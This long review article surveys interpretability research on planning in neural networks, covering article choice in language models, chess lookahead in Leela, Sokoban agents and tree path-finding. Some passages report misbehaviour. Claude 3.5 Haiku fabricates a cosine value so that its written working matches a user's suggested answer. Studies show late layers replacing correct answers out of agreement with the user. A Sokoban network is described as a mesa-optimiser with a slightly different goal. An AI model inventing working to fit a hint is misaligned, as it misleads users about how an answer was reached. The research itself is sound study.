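The "accountant" feature might raise the probability of "an" directly, because the vector it adds to the hidden state happens to point partly toward that word. If another part of the network promoted both articles equally, this small difference would settle the choice. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the noun features while freezing all the others, so that only direct effects remained. Removing the noun features then did less harm than without the freezing, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped, so most of their influence must pass through later features. Steering with the same noun features in children's stories often produced the noun, but seldom with "a" or "an" before it. A strong direct effect would have produced the article too.

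A model might instead store "an accountant" as a single unit spanning several tokens, and so retrieve the phrase rather than choose "an" to fit "accountant". To test this, the researchers used sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model must write "is" before "1" and "are" before any larger number. A model is much less likely to store "is 1 dog left" as one unit. Models with at least 8 billion weights always got "is" right, and changing the features for the number changed the verb. The smaller models mostly wrote "are", and some of them continued with "1 dog", which suggests that those models had done the subtraction but hadn't used the result to choose the verb.

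Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, tested the stored-phrase idea differently, using invented words. They studied three models with 1 to 3 billion weights. They first examined the vectors that represent each vocabulary item and found a single direction that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from the rest. They fitted it only to words whose spelling matches their sound, but across the three models it correctly sorted 129 of 132 exceptions, such as "hour" and "university".

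They then made 500 artificial vocabulary items, put each into a Chinese sentence, and had the models translate the sentence into English. Moving an item along the sound direction shifted the models from "a" toward "an". The models could not have memorised articles for these items, which did not exist during training, so the rule evidently applies to new words. However, the noun was already in the prompt, so the models did not have to come up with it.

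### Spanish, Chinese and a forecast of the next word

Hanna and Ameisen's results were much weaker in Spanish, where the article has to match the noun's gender. For example, the answer to a question about a sea animal with eight tentacles is "el pulpo".

| Choice | Test sentences | Harder form | Recall of harder form in Qwen3 14B | Effect of changing features for the later word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
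| a / an | 458 | an | Above 0.8 | Clear for "an" |
| is / are | 360 | is | 1.0 | Clear for "is" |
| el / la | 411 | la | At most 0.6 | Little |

Few features for the upcoming noun were active in the Spanish sentences, and some of those were for the English word, which has no gender. The researchers suggest that Qwen3 may not be good enough at Spanish. In Chinese, which it handles well, they tested measure words, which go between a number and a noun, much like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". Replacing the features for one noun with those for another produced the expected measure word in 20% of cases in the weakest model and 52% in the strongest, but the test used only ten sentences. Direct effects alone accounted for about half of the change, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns.

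Kim and Lee also looked for evidence in ordinary English text that a model predicts the noun before choosing the article. They trained a linear map from the hidden state just before "a" or "an" to the state one token later, from which the model predicts the following word. In the late layers, the correct word was among the map's top five predictions about 90% of the time, far more often than before randomly chosen tokens. They then used the map to translate the sound direction back to the earlier position. Steering along the translated direction reversed the article in 84% to 90% of cases at the best layers. The same analysis worked for Italian and French articles that depend on the sound of the next word, in models built for those languages.

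These figures come from favourable cases, because Kim and Lee kept only examples where the model had correctly predicted both the article and the next word. That probably explains much of the contrast with the small Qwen3 models. Steering might also have reversed the article decision itself, not the model's forecast of the word after it. By the late layers, a hidden state may already contain the decision to write "an", and a map trained to predict the next word would learn that "an" precedes vowel sounds. Hanna and Ameisen's test is better on this point because it changes features for a particular noun.

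### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues applied their steering method to 20 pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". Each question suggested one noun, and they steered the model toward the other at a single token near the end of the question. Two worked examples preceded each question, so the models answered with an article and a noun.

Steering changed the article in the expected direction in all 23 models. It also made the new noun more common. However, the new noun appeared much less often on questions that strongly suggested the original noun than on questions meant to elicit the new one. Steering worked better on neutral questions that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?", where both "elephant" and "whale" fit.

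The cue problem that affects the rhyme experiments is less serious here. Even if steering only makes a question about eyes resemble a question about hearts, the model still has to get from that question to "a" before it has written "heart". But the steering vector might encode the article as well as the noun, since every question used for "heart" needs "a" and every question used for "eye" needs "an". Some of the change in articles could therefore occur without the model representing the noun.

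A smaller experiment with "is" and "are" in Gemma 3 27B shows why this matters. When the true answer was 1, steering toward 3 produced "are" in 53% of cases, but the model never went on to write "3". When the true answer was 3, steering toward 1 produced "is" in 9% of cases and "1" in 9%. One question, about seven keys of which four were lost, gave "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58%. If it was one of the ten test questions, it accounts for nearly all of the "is" average.

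Maar and colleagues ruled out one explanation for the switch to "1", that the model wrote "is" by mistake and then chose a number to agree with it. When they put "is" in the prompt without steering, the model never answered "1". Steering must therefore have changed something about the number in the cases where the model switched, but there were few such cases.

### Planning and improvisation in short programs

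Code has longer dependencies than the articles "a" and "an" do. Nainani and colleagues took 60 short Python problems that the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B could solve and applied the same criteria as for the carrot couplet. A feature counts as planning only if suppressing it removes the later token and changes the tokens leading up to it. If a feature points toward a later token but affects it only at the last moment, they call the process improvisation. They give no verdict if the later token already appears in the prompt or suppression turns the output into nonsense.

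They could classify 24 of the 60 problems, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The model also switched between the two within a single program.

In one problem, the model had to sort pairs by their second value. It wrote:

`sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`

The "1" selects the second value, because Python counts from zero. A feature pointing toward "1" was active at "sorted", and suppressing it made the model write a closing bracket instead of the comma. The program then sorted by the wrong value and failed its test. The "1" comes eight tokens after the comma, about the same distance as between the line break and the rhyme in the carrot couplet.

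The criteria are easier to meet in code than they look, though the distance is impressive. If the model closes the bracket instead of writing the comma, there is no place for the rest of the expression, so the "1" disappears automatically. The feature might also represent "second value", which the instructions mention. The model needs that information to recognize that it must specify a sorting rule, whether or not it has represented the token "1" as something to write later. A more convincing intervention would replace "1" with "2" and check whether the model still wrote the comma and the sorting rule, but sorted by the third value.

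The base model solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. The researchers had selected problems that the instruction-tuned model could solve, which favours that model in the comparison, and the planning problems may also have been harder. They found planning features in the base model too, sometimes for the wrong token. On a problem about tetrahedral numbers, it had features for both the "2" in the correct formula and a minus sign that led to a wrong one. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula. As with "rabbit" and "habit", this shows that two candidates competed, but not that the model compared where each would lead.

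### Working back from a suggested answer

The researchers who traced the carrot couplet also found Claude 3.5 Haiku working backward in arithmetic. A user asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku cannot calculate this cosine directly, but in its written working it gave the value as 0.8, which makes 4 when multiplied by 5.

The attribution graph traced 0.8 back to the suggested answer and to the multiplication that came next. Features for "4" and for dividing by 5 led to a feature for the result, 0.8. Suppressing the features for "4" or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's working consistently ended at the new one. On a problem Haiku could solve, the square root of 0.64, it worked out the root of 64 and reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

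This is closer to the everyday meaning of planning than choosing "an" is, because the model has to work backward from 4 to find that the cosine must be 4/5. But the user supplied the goal, so the experiment does not show Haiku choosing one for itself. It also does not show that an early representation of "4" directly causes the final "4", since any model that wrote 0.8 and multiplied it by five correctly would get 4. The evidence that Haiku worked backward from 4 to 0.8 is good, but the step from 0.8 to 4 may be ordinary arithmetic. The graph also does not explain why Haiku used the hint.

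A model that gives a hinted answer might have given it without the hint. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) calls reasoning "motivated" if the model would have answered differently without the hint, and "aligned" if it would have given the same answer. The study uses probes on hidden states to tell the two apart, including before the model has written any reasoning. Unlike the interventions on Haiku, such probes cannot show that the information they detect affects the written reasoning.

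### How much a one-word horizon shows about longer plans

The article experiments show that a model can represent a noun before writing it and use it to choose the preceding article. This refutes the assumption behind the next-token-only reading, that choosing the next token never requires representing a later one. The results are still consistent with the reading's literal wording, because the model needs the noun partly to choose the next token.

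Cases like choosing "an" to fit "accountant" are poor evidence about longer plans. The model doesn't need to have stored "accountant" after writing "an", because it can work out the noun again from the description, which is still in the text. In the carrot couplet, the model has to keep its choice of "rabbit" for about eight tokens or recover the same word from the line break each time.

Training also rewards choosing the right article much more than preparing for a rhyme, since articles are far more common than verse. Consistent with this, Qwen3 14B handles "an" well, but the middle words of its couplets showed no measurable preparation for a new rhyme.

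### One mechanism or many

When Anthropic presented the Haiku experiments on the Alignment Forum, a commenter suggested that the invented cosine was a special case of planning ahead. In both the couplet and the calculation, the model first chooses an endpoint and then finds steps that lead to it. Maar and colleagues similarly conclude from their question-answering results that implicit planning is a general mechanism, not one specific to poetry.

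Their own circuit analysis supports a narrower claim. In Gemma 2 9B, the two attention heads in layers 30 and 31 that carry rhyme information contributed little to question answering, where a head in layer 39 seemed particularly important. In both circuits, attention brings information forward and later layers turn it into particular words, but much of what a transformer does follows that pattern.

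Hanna and Ameisen argue that models learn to plan piecemeal. In their account, a model develops a mechanism early for a frequent pattern that matters a lot for the loss, such as "a" and "an", but may never develop one for a rarer or harder pattern if it is too small to learn both. Other contrasts within single models support this view. Gemma 2 2B improvised the carrot couplet but met the criteria for planning in some programs. Among the Qwen3 models, the base versions were slightly better than the instruction-tuned ones at "a" and "an" but much worse at "is" and "are", even though they could do the subtraction. If both tasks relied on one general ability, further training should have improved both or worsened both.

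The tasks probably do share one component, the feature for the coming noun. The "accountant" feature is an ordinary word feature, and any circuit that needs a coming noun can use it. A model seems to learn separately how to get from that feature to the right earlier word. The Chinese graphs, for example, contained features for the coming noun and for measure words in general, but often none for the specific measure word required.

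Kim and Lee used invented words to show that such a connection can extend to nouns the model has never seen, so it is not just a list of memorised pairs. Because this generalisation is within one rule, testing for a general planning mechanism would take a different experiment. Researchers could teach models a made-up rule that requires an earlier word to agree with a later one, and see whether models that already handle "an" learn it faster than equally capable models that do not handle "an".

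## Lookahead in a chess-playing network

Chess allows a cleaner test of lookahead than verse. Many lines can lead up to "rabbit", but a chess puzzle has a single winning first move, and that move often works only because of a later one. If a network picks the right first move in one forward pass, researchers can test whether information about the later move helped it choose. Much of this research concerns Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess engine.

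### One forward pass per position

The full engine combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies only the policy network, without the search. This network takes one board position and assigns a probability to every legal move in a single forward pass, so any lookahead must happen within that pass. A bot that used a slightly smaller network of this kind, without search, reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far better than most amateurs.

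The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It treats the 64 squares of the board as a language model treats tokens, so it has a hidden state for every square at every layer. To score a move, it uses only the final hidden states of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Because of this layout, if the network represents a rook arriving on h4, the hidden state at h4 is a natural place to look for that information. *Chessformer* (2026) uses the same layout in a related network to attribute each activation of a learned feature to a particular square.

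These studies count each player's turn as one move, so the network chooses the first move, the opponent replies with the second, and the player's next turn is the third. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a known best continuation. They discarded puzzles in which a much weaker Leela network, with 390,000 weights, gave the player's winning moves more than a small probability, since simple rules of thumb may be enough to solve those. They kept only puzzles in which the full-sized network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50% and the opponent had one fairly obvious reply. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original.

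### A knight sacrifice followed by mate

In one of these puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6, where Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Without the rook move, White would have lost a knight for nothing.

For their first experiment, Jenner and colleagues made an altered copy of each position, for example by adding a pawn or moving a piece. They chose changes that made the large network give the winning move a low probability but barely affected the weak network, so that the change would mainly affect a network that looked ahead. In the knight puzzle, the changed square was h6, which is on the same file as h4 and where a piece might block the rook's attack.

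The researchers then patched the hidden state of one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run. In the early layers of the knight puzzle, patching h6 had the largest effect, as expected, since the two boards differed only there. In the middle layers, the largest effect came from patching h4, where the rook would land two turns later. In the late layers, it came from patching g6, which the network uses to score the knight move. Information about the rook's square therefore seems to reach the knight's square partway through the network.

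The same pattern held across the puzzles. The researchers measured the effect in log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the right first move. Patching the third move's landing square at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% to 13%. They compared this with patching whichever other square had the largest effect in each puzzle, leaving out the changed square and the first move's landing square. That lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50% to 37%. The comparison is demanding because the square is chosen from 61 candidates in every puzzle for having the largest effect.

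The second line of evidence concerns how information moves between squares. Of the network's 360 attention heads, one called L12H12 had by far the largest effect when the researchers patched each head's output. In the knight puzzle, this head would move information from h4 to g6. The researchers tested this by zeroing the single attention weight that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first's. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 attention weights together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, zeroing the single weight lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, so the head can be only one of the routes the information takes.

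For the third line of evidence, the researchers trained a probe to find the third move's landing square. It compares the hidden state **h**₁ at the first move's landing square with the hidden state **h**ᵧ at every square *y* on the board:

P(third move lands on *y*) = softmax((U**h**ᵧ) · (V**h**₁))

U and V are matrices of learned weights. In the knight puzzle, the probe receives g6 as the first landing square and should predict h4. On puzzles left out of its training, it predicted the correct square 92% of the time. A second probe of the same form then predicts the square the piece comes from, which is d4 here.

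As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights. This probe scored 15%, well above the 1.6% expected from guessing among 64 squares, because even a random network passes on some information about where the pieces stand. The gap between this score and the trained network's shows that training gave the network most of what the probe uses. However, the probe might be guessing the third move from a good description of the attacks on the current board, without the network having worked that move out.

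### Recognising a pattern or calculating a line

Together, these results meet a modest definition of lookahead, because information tied to a future move affects the choice of the present one. They do not show that the network works through the line move by move. A sacrifice that lets a rook give mate is a familiar pattern in chess, and a network that had learned this pattern could mark g6 for the sacrifice and h4 for the mate without working out Black's reply in between. Patching h4 would then disrupt the pattern, and a probe could still read h4 from the network's activations.

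Another experiment provides further evidence of calculation. The researchers identified 22 attention heads in Leela that follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. In each puzzle, they stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from reading that move's landing square. If a rook landed on h4, for example, the network could still represent the move but would lose much of its information about what the rook attacks from there. The experiment used only puzzles that continue past the third move, so that there were consequences left to work out. In 60% of them, the log odds of the right first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

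The evidence that the network calculates ahead is weaker for the opponent's reply. Patching the second move's landing square had no comparable effect, even in puzzles where the first two moves landed on different squares. The puzzles were chosen to have an obvious reply, which may be why patching it mattered little. Removing the opponent's best reply also gives the network no reason to rate the first move lower. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later showed that probes can read the opponent's replies from the hidden states, but again found no strong direct effect from patching them.

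Sacrifices are also overrepresented in the puzzles. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. In the remaining 17%, the effects were generally weaker, and the single attention weight in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined. The clearest part of the mechanism may therefore be specialised for sacrifices.

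Jenner and colleagues show that Leela uses future moves in some difficult positions. They do not claim that it looks ahead in every position, and their evidence can't show how often it does so in ordinary games. They also did not recover a full algorithm, though researchers have come closer to doing so in networks that solve Sokoban puzzles.

### Lines of up to seven moves

Cruz extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the first move in most types of puzzle. For the seventh move, the effect was small, and a probe did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. The limit therefore seems to be about seven moves, or four as chess players usually count them, with a turn by each side as one move.

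How much a future move mattered varied greatly with the sequence of moves in the line. It mattered most when the opponent had just captured the player's piece and the player then moved to a different square, and least when the player recaptured on the square of the opponent's last move. This ordering held for the third and fifth moves, and less clearly for the seventh. A network that had learned a separate rule for each depth would be less likely to show this regularity, so Leela probably reuses some of the same mechanisms at different points in a line.

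The network uses more than one mechanism, though. L12H12 contributed most in lines that ended in checkmate, while a neighbouring head, L12H17, contributed more in lines that didn't. In three-move puzzles where all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching, and suggests that future work could separate the two by testing the network on chess with slightly changed rules, where familiar patterns would sometimes lead it to the wrong move.

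### Two candidate lines and the question of search

Jenner and colleagues studied only the best line in each puzzle, so their results don't show whether Leela searches. Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and in which each move was followed by a fairly predictable reply and third move. To keep the effects of the two lines separate, their first and third moves had to land on four different squares, and the correct line could not end in checkmate. Of about 4 million Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified.

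Cruz then patched squares in one line and measured the effect on the other. Patching the landing square of the rival line's third move often made the network more likely to choose the main line's first move, and vice versa. Each candidate first move thus seems to depend on its own follow-up. L12H12 carried information from the third move to the first within each line, with little sign that it carried information between the lines.

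The network could produce this result without comparing the lines internally. It gives every move a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose two moves have equal scores and share all the probability. If patching lowers the second move's score by 1, the first move's probability rises from 50% to 73%, even though nothing about the first line has changed.

A newer Leela network also seems to handle its candidate moves separately. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke down the network's attention and multi-layer perceptron layers into sparse features. For each position, they found the 100 features that most influenced each of the two likeliest moves. The average overlap was 7% of all features in the two sets combined, or about 13 shared features. When the network strongly favoured one move,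 the overlap was below 2%. Features also influenced others for the same move much more than they influenced features for the rival move.

A network that processes each line separately can still be searching. A conventional chess program can also score each line separately and then play the move with the best score. If search means any lookahead that compares several continuations, Leela probably does it in these puzzles, comparing them when it turns scores into probabilities. This is more than researchers have shown for "rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where no step seemed to evaluate what followed from each candidate. But it is much less than a tree search. Nobody has shown that Leela weighs several possible replies by the opponent, and Cruz excluded puzzles in which the opponent had two good replies.

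### Solutions that the network finds and drops

A network can look ahead and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same Leela network as Jenner and colleagues. They computed move probabilities at every layer by leaving out what the later layers would have added and passing the hidden states to the network's usual output stage. In 8,648 puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the right move was the top choice at some middle layer but not in the final output. With similar selection rules, the network solved 23,601 puzzles.

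In one forgotten puzzle, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check and forcing mate on the next turn. The network rates a losing queen retreat to c8 more highly.

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 | 46% | 48% | 88% | 31% | 6% |
| Queen retreats to c8 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.07% | 2% | 37% |

The winning move is the top choice from the first layer, long before any lookahead could have finished. It is a capture, and the early layers favour captures in general. The policies read from the middle layers also play poorly, with ratings of around 1,000 against the full network's 2,268. A weak policy that favours captures and checks will sometimes pick a winning sacrifice by accident, so finding the right move at a middle layer is not enough to show that the network worked it out. The rise from 60% at layer 11 to 88% at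 layer 12 is more suggestive of lookahead, because layer 12 is where L12H12 passes information back from the third move.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the lookahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square was again unusually important, though the effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles. A probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In the f1 puzzle, zeroing the one attention weight in L12H12 cut the remaining probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

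They also tested whether the middle-layer solutions depended on lookahead, using 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown signs of lookahead and the right move still ranked first at layer 13, the second-to-last layer. Zeroing the same weight knocked the right move out of first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they zeroed all the head's other weights instead. Zeroing the corresponding weight in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These are minimum estimates, because the information can take other routes. The results show that many of the forgotten solutions relied on lookahead, but some of the others may have come from rules of thumb.

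### A bias toward safe play

About 87% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of the puzzles the network chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which makes sense in ordinary games, where giving up a piece usually loses. To measure this, they took the king-safety and threat formulas from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and calculated how each layer's preferred moves would change those values. The early and middle layers favoured moves that attacked the opponent. The late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

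They then steered the network against this tendency by adding a vector at layer 13 that reduced the weight on countering the opponent's threats. The steered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Steering in random directions worked far less well.

This is good evidence that a bias toward safety contributes to the errors, but the 71.7% probably overstates how much it explains. Attacking moves do well in puzzles, so any push toward attack should raise the score. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier solution to recover. The difference suggests that an earlier solution helps, although the network may also be easier to steer to the right move on forgotten puzzles. With steering, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed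 129 it had previously solved.

A case study by Lin and colleagues gives similar evidence. Their newer network could checkmate in one move but gave that move a probability of only 28.8%, less than it gave a pawn capture. When they suppressed a feature that detected one of the player's own pawns near the king, the mating move's probability rose to 90.6%. Removing the pawn from the board had almost the same effect, although the pawn played no part in the mate. They traced the error to defensive features that carried too much weight.

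The training objective does not explain these mistakes. Leela's developers trained the network to match how often a tree search visited each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the right move. If these positions had come up in training, the network's target would have favored the right move.

### Inferring the process from a wrong answer

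Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, often on the player's second turn. In many of these, Leela had information about the mating move that raised the probability of the right first move, even though its final answer was wrong. You can't tell from a wrong answer alone whether Leela failed to look ahead or a later step outweighed what lookahead found. Someone who saw only the answers might therefore reasonably but mistakenly conclude that Leela could not look even two turns ahead in these puzzles.

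The same caution applies to the planning tests that language models failed in 2023 and 2024. But the chess result is no reason to assume that those models had a correct plan and dropped it. Sandmann and colleagues could make their case only because they could inspect and intervene on the network's hidden states.

The network also "finds the solution" only in a narrow sense. It has a second output that estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss. In the forgotten puzzles, this output gave the player an average winning chance of 21.6% before the first move and 75.6% after the right one. So by the end of the forward pass, the network as a whole did not rate these positions as wins. The right move could be read from the middle layers, but no part of the final output reflected it.

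Something similar happens in language models. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which a correct answer was readable at a middle layer but late layers replaced it, either because the prompt contained false examples or because the model tended to agree with the user. Those cases involve facts and classifications rather than plans, so it remains an open question whether a language model ever chooses a good ending for a line and then loses it in the same way. Their evidence for Leela is also limited, since they saw forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but ran the causal tests on only one.

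### From chess to language

A single forward pass through Leela, a 15-layer transformer, can use a later move to help choose the present one. This is evidence against the idea that a fixed amount of computation per output rules out lookahead. It is much weaker evidence that language models look ahead, because they differ from Leela in relevant ways.

In Leela, attention runs in both directions, so information can pass between any two squares, and each square where a future move might land has its own hidden state from the start. Information can move "backward in time", from the third move to the first, because "time" here means the order of the game, not the order of the input. A language model at a line break has no hidden state for the last word of the next line. To plan that word, it has to represent it at a position it has already reached, alongside whatever else that position holds,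 which makes planning harder for the model to organise and harder for researchers to find.

Leela also doesn't carry a plan from one move to the next. After the opponent replies, the network starts afresh from the new board, so its earlier information about a rook on h4 cannot itself cause the rook move. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, can go back to the hidden state at the line break when it writes "rabbit". The chess experiments are therefore relevant to backward planning, but not to whether a network can retain a goal until it acts on it.

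Training may be the most important difference between Leela and language models. Leela learned from the results of a search, so its training rewarded it for matching explicit lookahead in every position, but most words in ordinary text don't depend on a distant ending. Jenner and colleagues warn that chess may favour lookahead unusually strongly.

Reinforcement learning narrows this gap somewhat. When developers train a language model on problems with checkable answers, the model writes many solutions, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Sandmann and colleagues compare this to Leela's training, because in both cases a network learns from the results of exploring many paths. They also note that Leela's search can correct a poor initial judgment of a move by evaluating the positions it leads to, while a language model that samples whole solutions gets no such correction. If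 the model's existing tendencies keep it from ever writing a correct solution, training has none to reinforce.

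## Planning in networks that solve Sokoban and search trees

For a small enough puzzle, researchers can write down the whole plan, such as the squares a box must cross, and compare it step by step with what a network represents. In chess, even a forced win has side lines that nobody writes out in full. Researchers have made this comparison most thoroughly for a network that learned the puzzle game Sokoban by trial and error, and for a transformer that learned to find paths through trees by predicting tokens.

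### Extra steps before the first move

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets in an 8×8 playing area.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train a network to play Sokoban. They gave it no search program and no model of what its moves would do. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries its hidden state from one move to the next. The main version has three layers and runs them three times before each move. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set.

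Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, saying that a planner should generalise to new situations, learn from little data and do better with more time to think. They tested the last of these by making the network stand still for up to 10 steps at the start of a level, which let it keep computing while the board stayed the same. Its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) replicated the design and found that this benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps. With further training, the benefit grew on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned to solve more of the medium levels without extra time.

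These results suggest that the network works out its moves gradually, but they don't reveal what it computes while it stands still.

### Reading and editing the plan

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard. To count as planning, an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts.

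Their network had the same design, with 32 numbers for each square of the board at each layer. They trained one linear probe to predict from those numbers which way the next box to leave the square would go, or that no box would leave it again. Another probe predicted from which direction the agent would next step onto the square. They got the right answers by letting the agent finish each level. Each probe had only 160 weights, too few to solve the puzzle by itself, and did far better than a probe trained on the board itself. Adding the numbers for neighbouring squares barely improved the predictions, so the network seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

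Across the whole board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers, the decoded routes increasingly matched what it later did. In some levels, the decoded plan began with an obvious route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one.

Bush and colleagues then edited the agent's plan. They designed levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its vector for a direction at the start of the long route. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. At the third layer, edits succeeded in 98.8% of cases for the agent's own route and 80.6% for a box's route. Edits with random vectors of similar length succeeded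 in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively.

The researchers kept the short route marked "never" at every step, so it is not surprising that the agent avoided it. The better evidence is that the network filled in the rest of the long route when they supplied only its first direction. In most of the rhyme experiments, by comparison, only the last word had to change.

### How the network extends and abandons routes

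The only evidence Bush and colleagues had that the network evaluates its plans was a set of selected examples. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found much of the mechanism in the weights of a similar network.

Each of the 32 numbers at a square belongs to a channel, which has one number for every square on the board. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means the network will push a box right from there. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 hold parts of routes. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

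The network starts routes at the boxes and the targets. One set of weights then extends each route to the next square, forward from a box or backward from a target. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when it can't go straight. Walls produce negative values, which the same weights carry back along the route, erasing it.

In one level, a route growing back from the target reached a junction and went straight on. It hit a wall, turned, and hit another. The negative value at the second wall spread back towards the junction, the failed route faded, and the route in the other direction grew until it met the one coming from the box. When the researchers forced the values near that wall to be positive, the network drew a route straight through it. They repeated this intervention on cases from 512 levels. In channels for moves more than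 about ten steps away, it kept the neighbouring part of the route from fading 85.1% of the time. The rate was lower in channels for nearer moves, at 48.9%, probably because negative values there also have other uses.

One of those uses is choosing between routes. If a box could go either down or right, the two channels suppress each other at that square until only the stronger one stays active. Removing the weights between them left both routes active. The network therefore represents alternatives, drops those that hit obstacles, and selects among the rest. This qualifies as search, and the evidence for it is much more direct than the evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku compares "rabbit" with "habit".

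The comparison is crude, however. The researchers gave the network two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer one because that route's signal was stronger when it arrived. Normally the network favours short routes only because they connect sooner. In training, the agent received a small penalty for every step, but the route channels don't represent that penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as an example of a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal optimisation. They describe its learned goal as slightly different from the one its developers rewarded.

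The channels can also be used to check how well probes capture the plan. The researchers tried to change the agent's action by editing either the channels or the directions that probes had found. For the agent's own movements, editing the channels worked 53.2% of the time, while editing the probe directions worked 20.7% of the time. The probes had also relied on channels that only correlated with the plan. So if steering a language model with a probe's vector has little effect, the model may still have a plan that the vector captures poorly.

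### A transformer that works back from the goal

The Sokoban network learned from rewards for solving levels. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studied planning in a network trained to predict tokens, a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million weights. Each prompt gave the connections in a 16-point tree, the root, and a goal at the end of one branch. The model had to write the path from the root to the goal, and got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

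Next-token training had failed on the path-star task, where only the first step requires foresight. In these trees, however, the path can branch at any distance from the goal. Choosing a branch just above the goal requires tracing back only one connection, so the model could probably learn these easy cases first and build on them.

Suppose the correct path is 3, 7, 12, 5. The first layer stores the start of each connection alongside its end, and copies the goal, 5, to the last position in the prompt. The second layer finds the connection that ends in 5 and adds 12 at that position. The third adds 7, and the fourth reaches 3, where the path begins, so the next token must be 7. Because the first layer only prepares the information, a six-layer model can trace back at most five connections this way.

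To test this account, the researchers replaced a layer's attention output with its output for a different tree that had the same point at the same height above the goal. If the layer only identifies that point, the replacement should not affect performance. The model kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five connections.

For longer paths, the model also traces back from other points in the tree. It stores these partial paths at positions that have no other use, such as commas, and later joins them. Replacing the hidden states at those positions had little or no effect on paths of up to five connections but a clear effect on longer ones. If this method also fails, the model is more likely to choose branches that don't end immediately, which is a reasonable guess when the goal is far away.

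Ordinary next-token training can therefore produce a network that represents later tokens and uses them to choose the current one. But the prompt supplies the goal, so the model never has to choose an ending as a poet does. Brinkmann and colleagues also trained the model on shuffled lists of connections but analysed only prompts that listed them from the ends of the branches up to the root.

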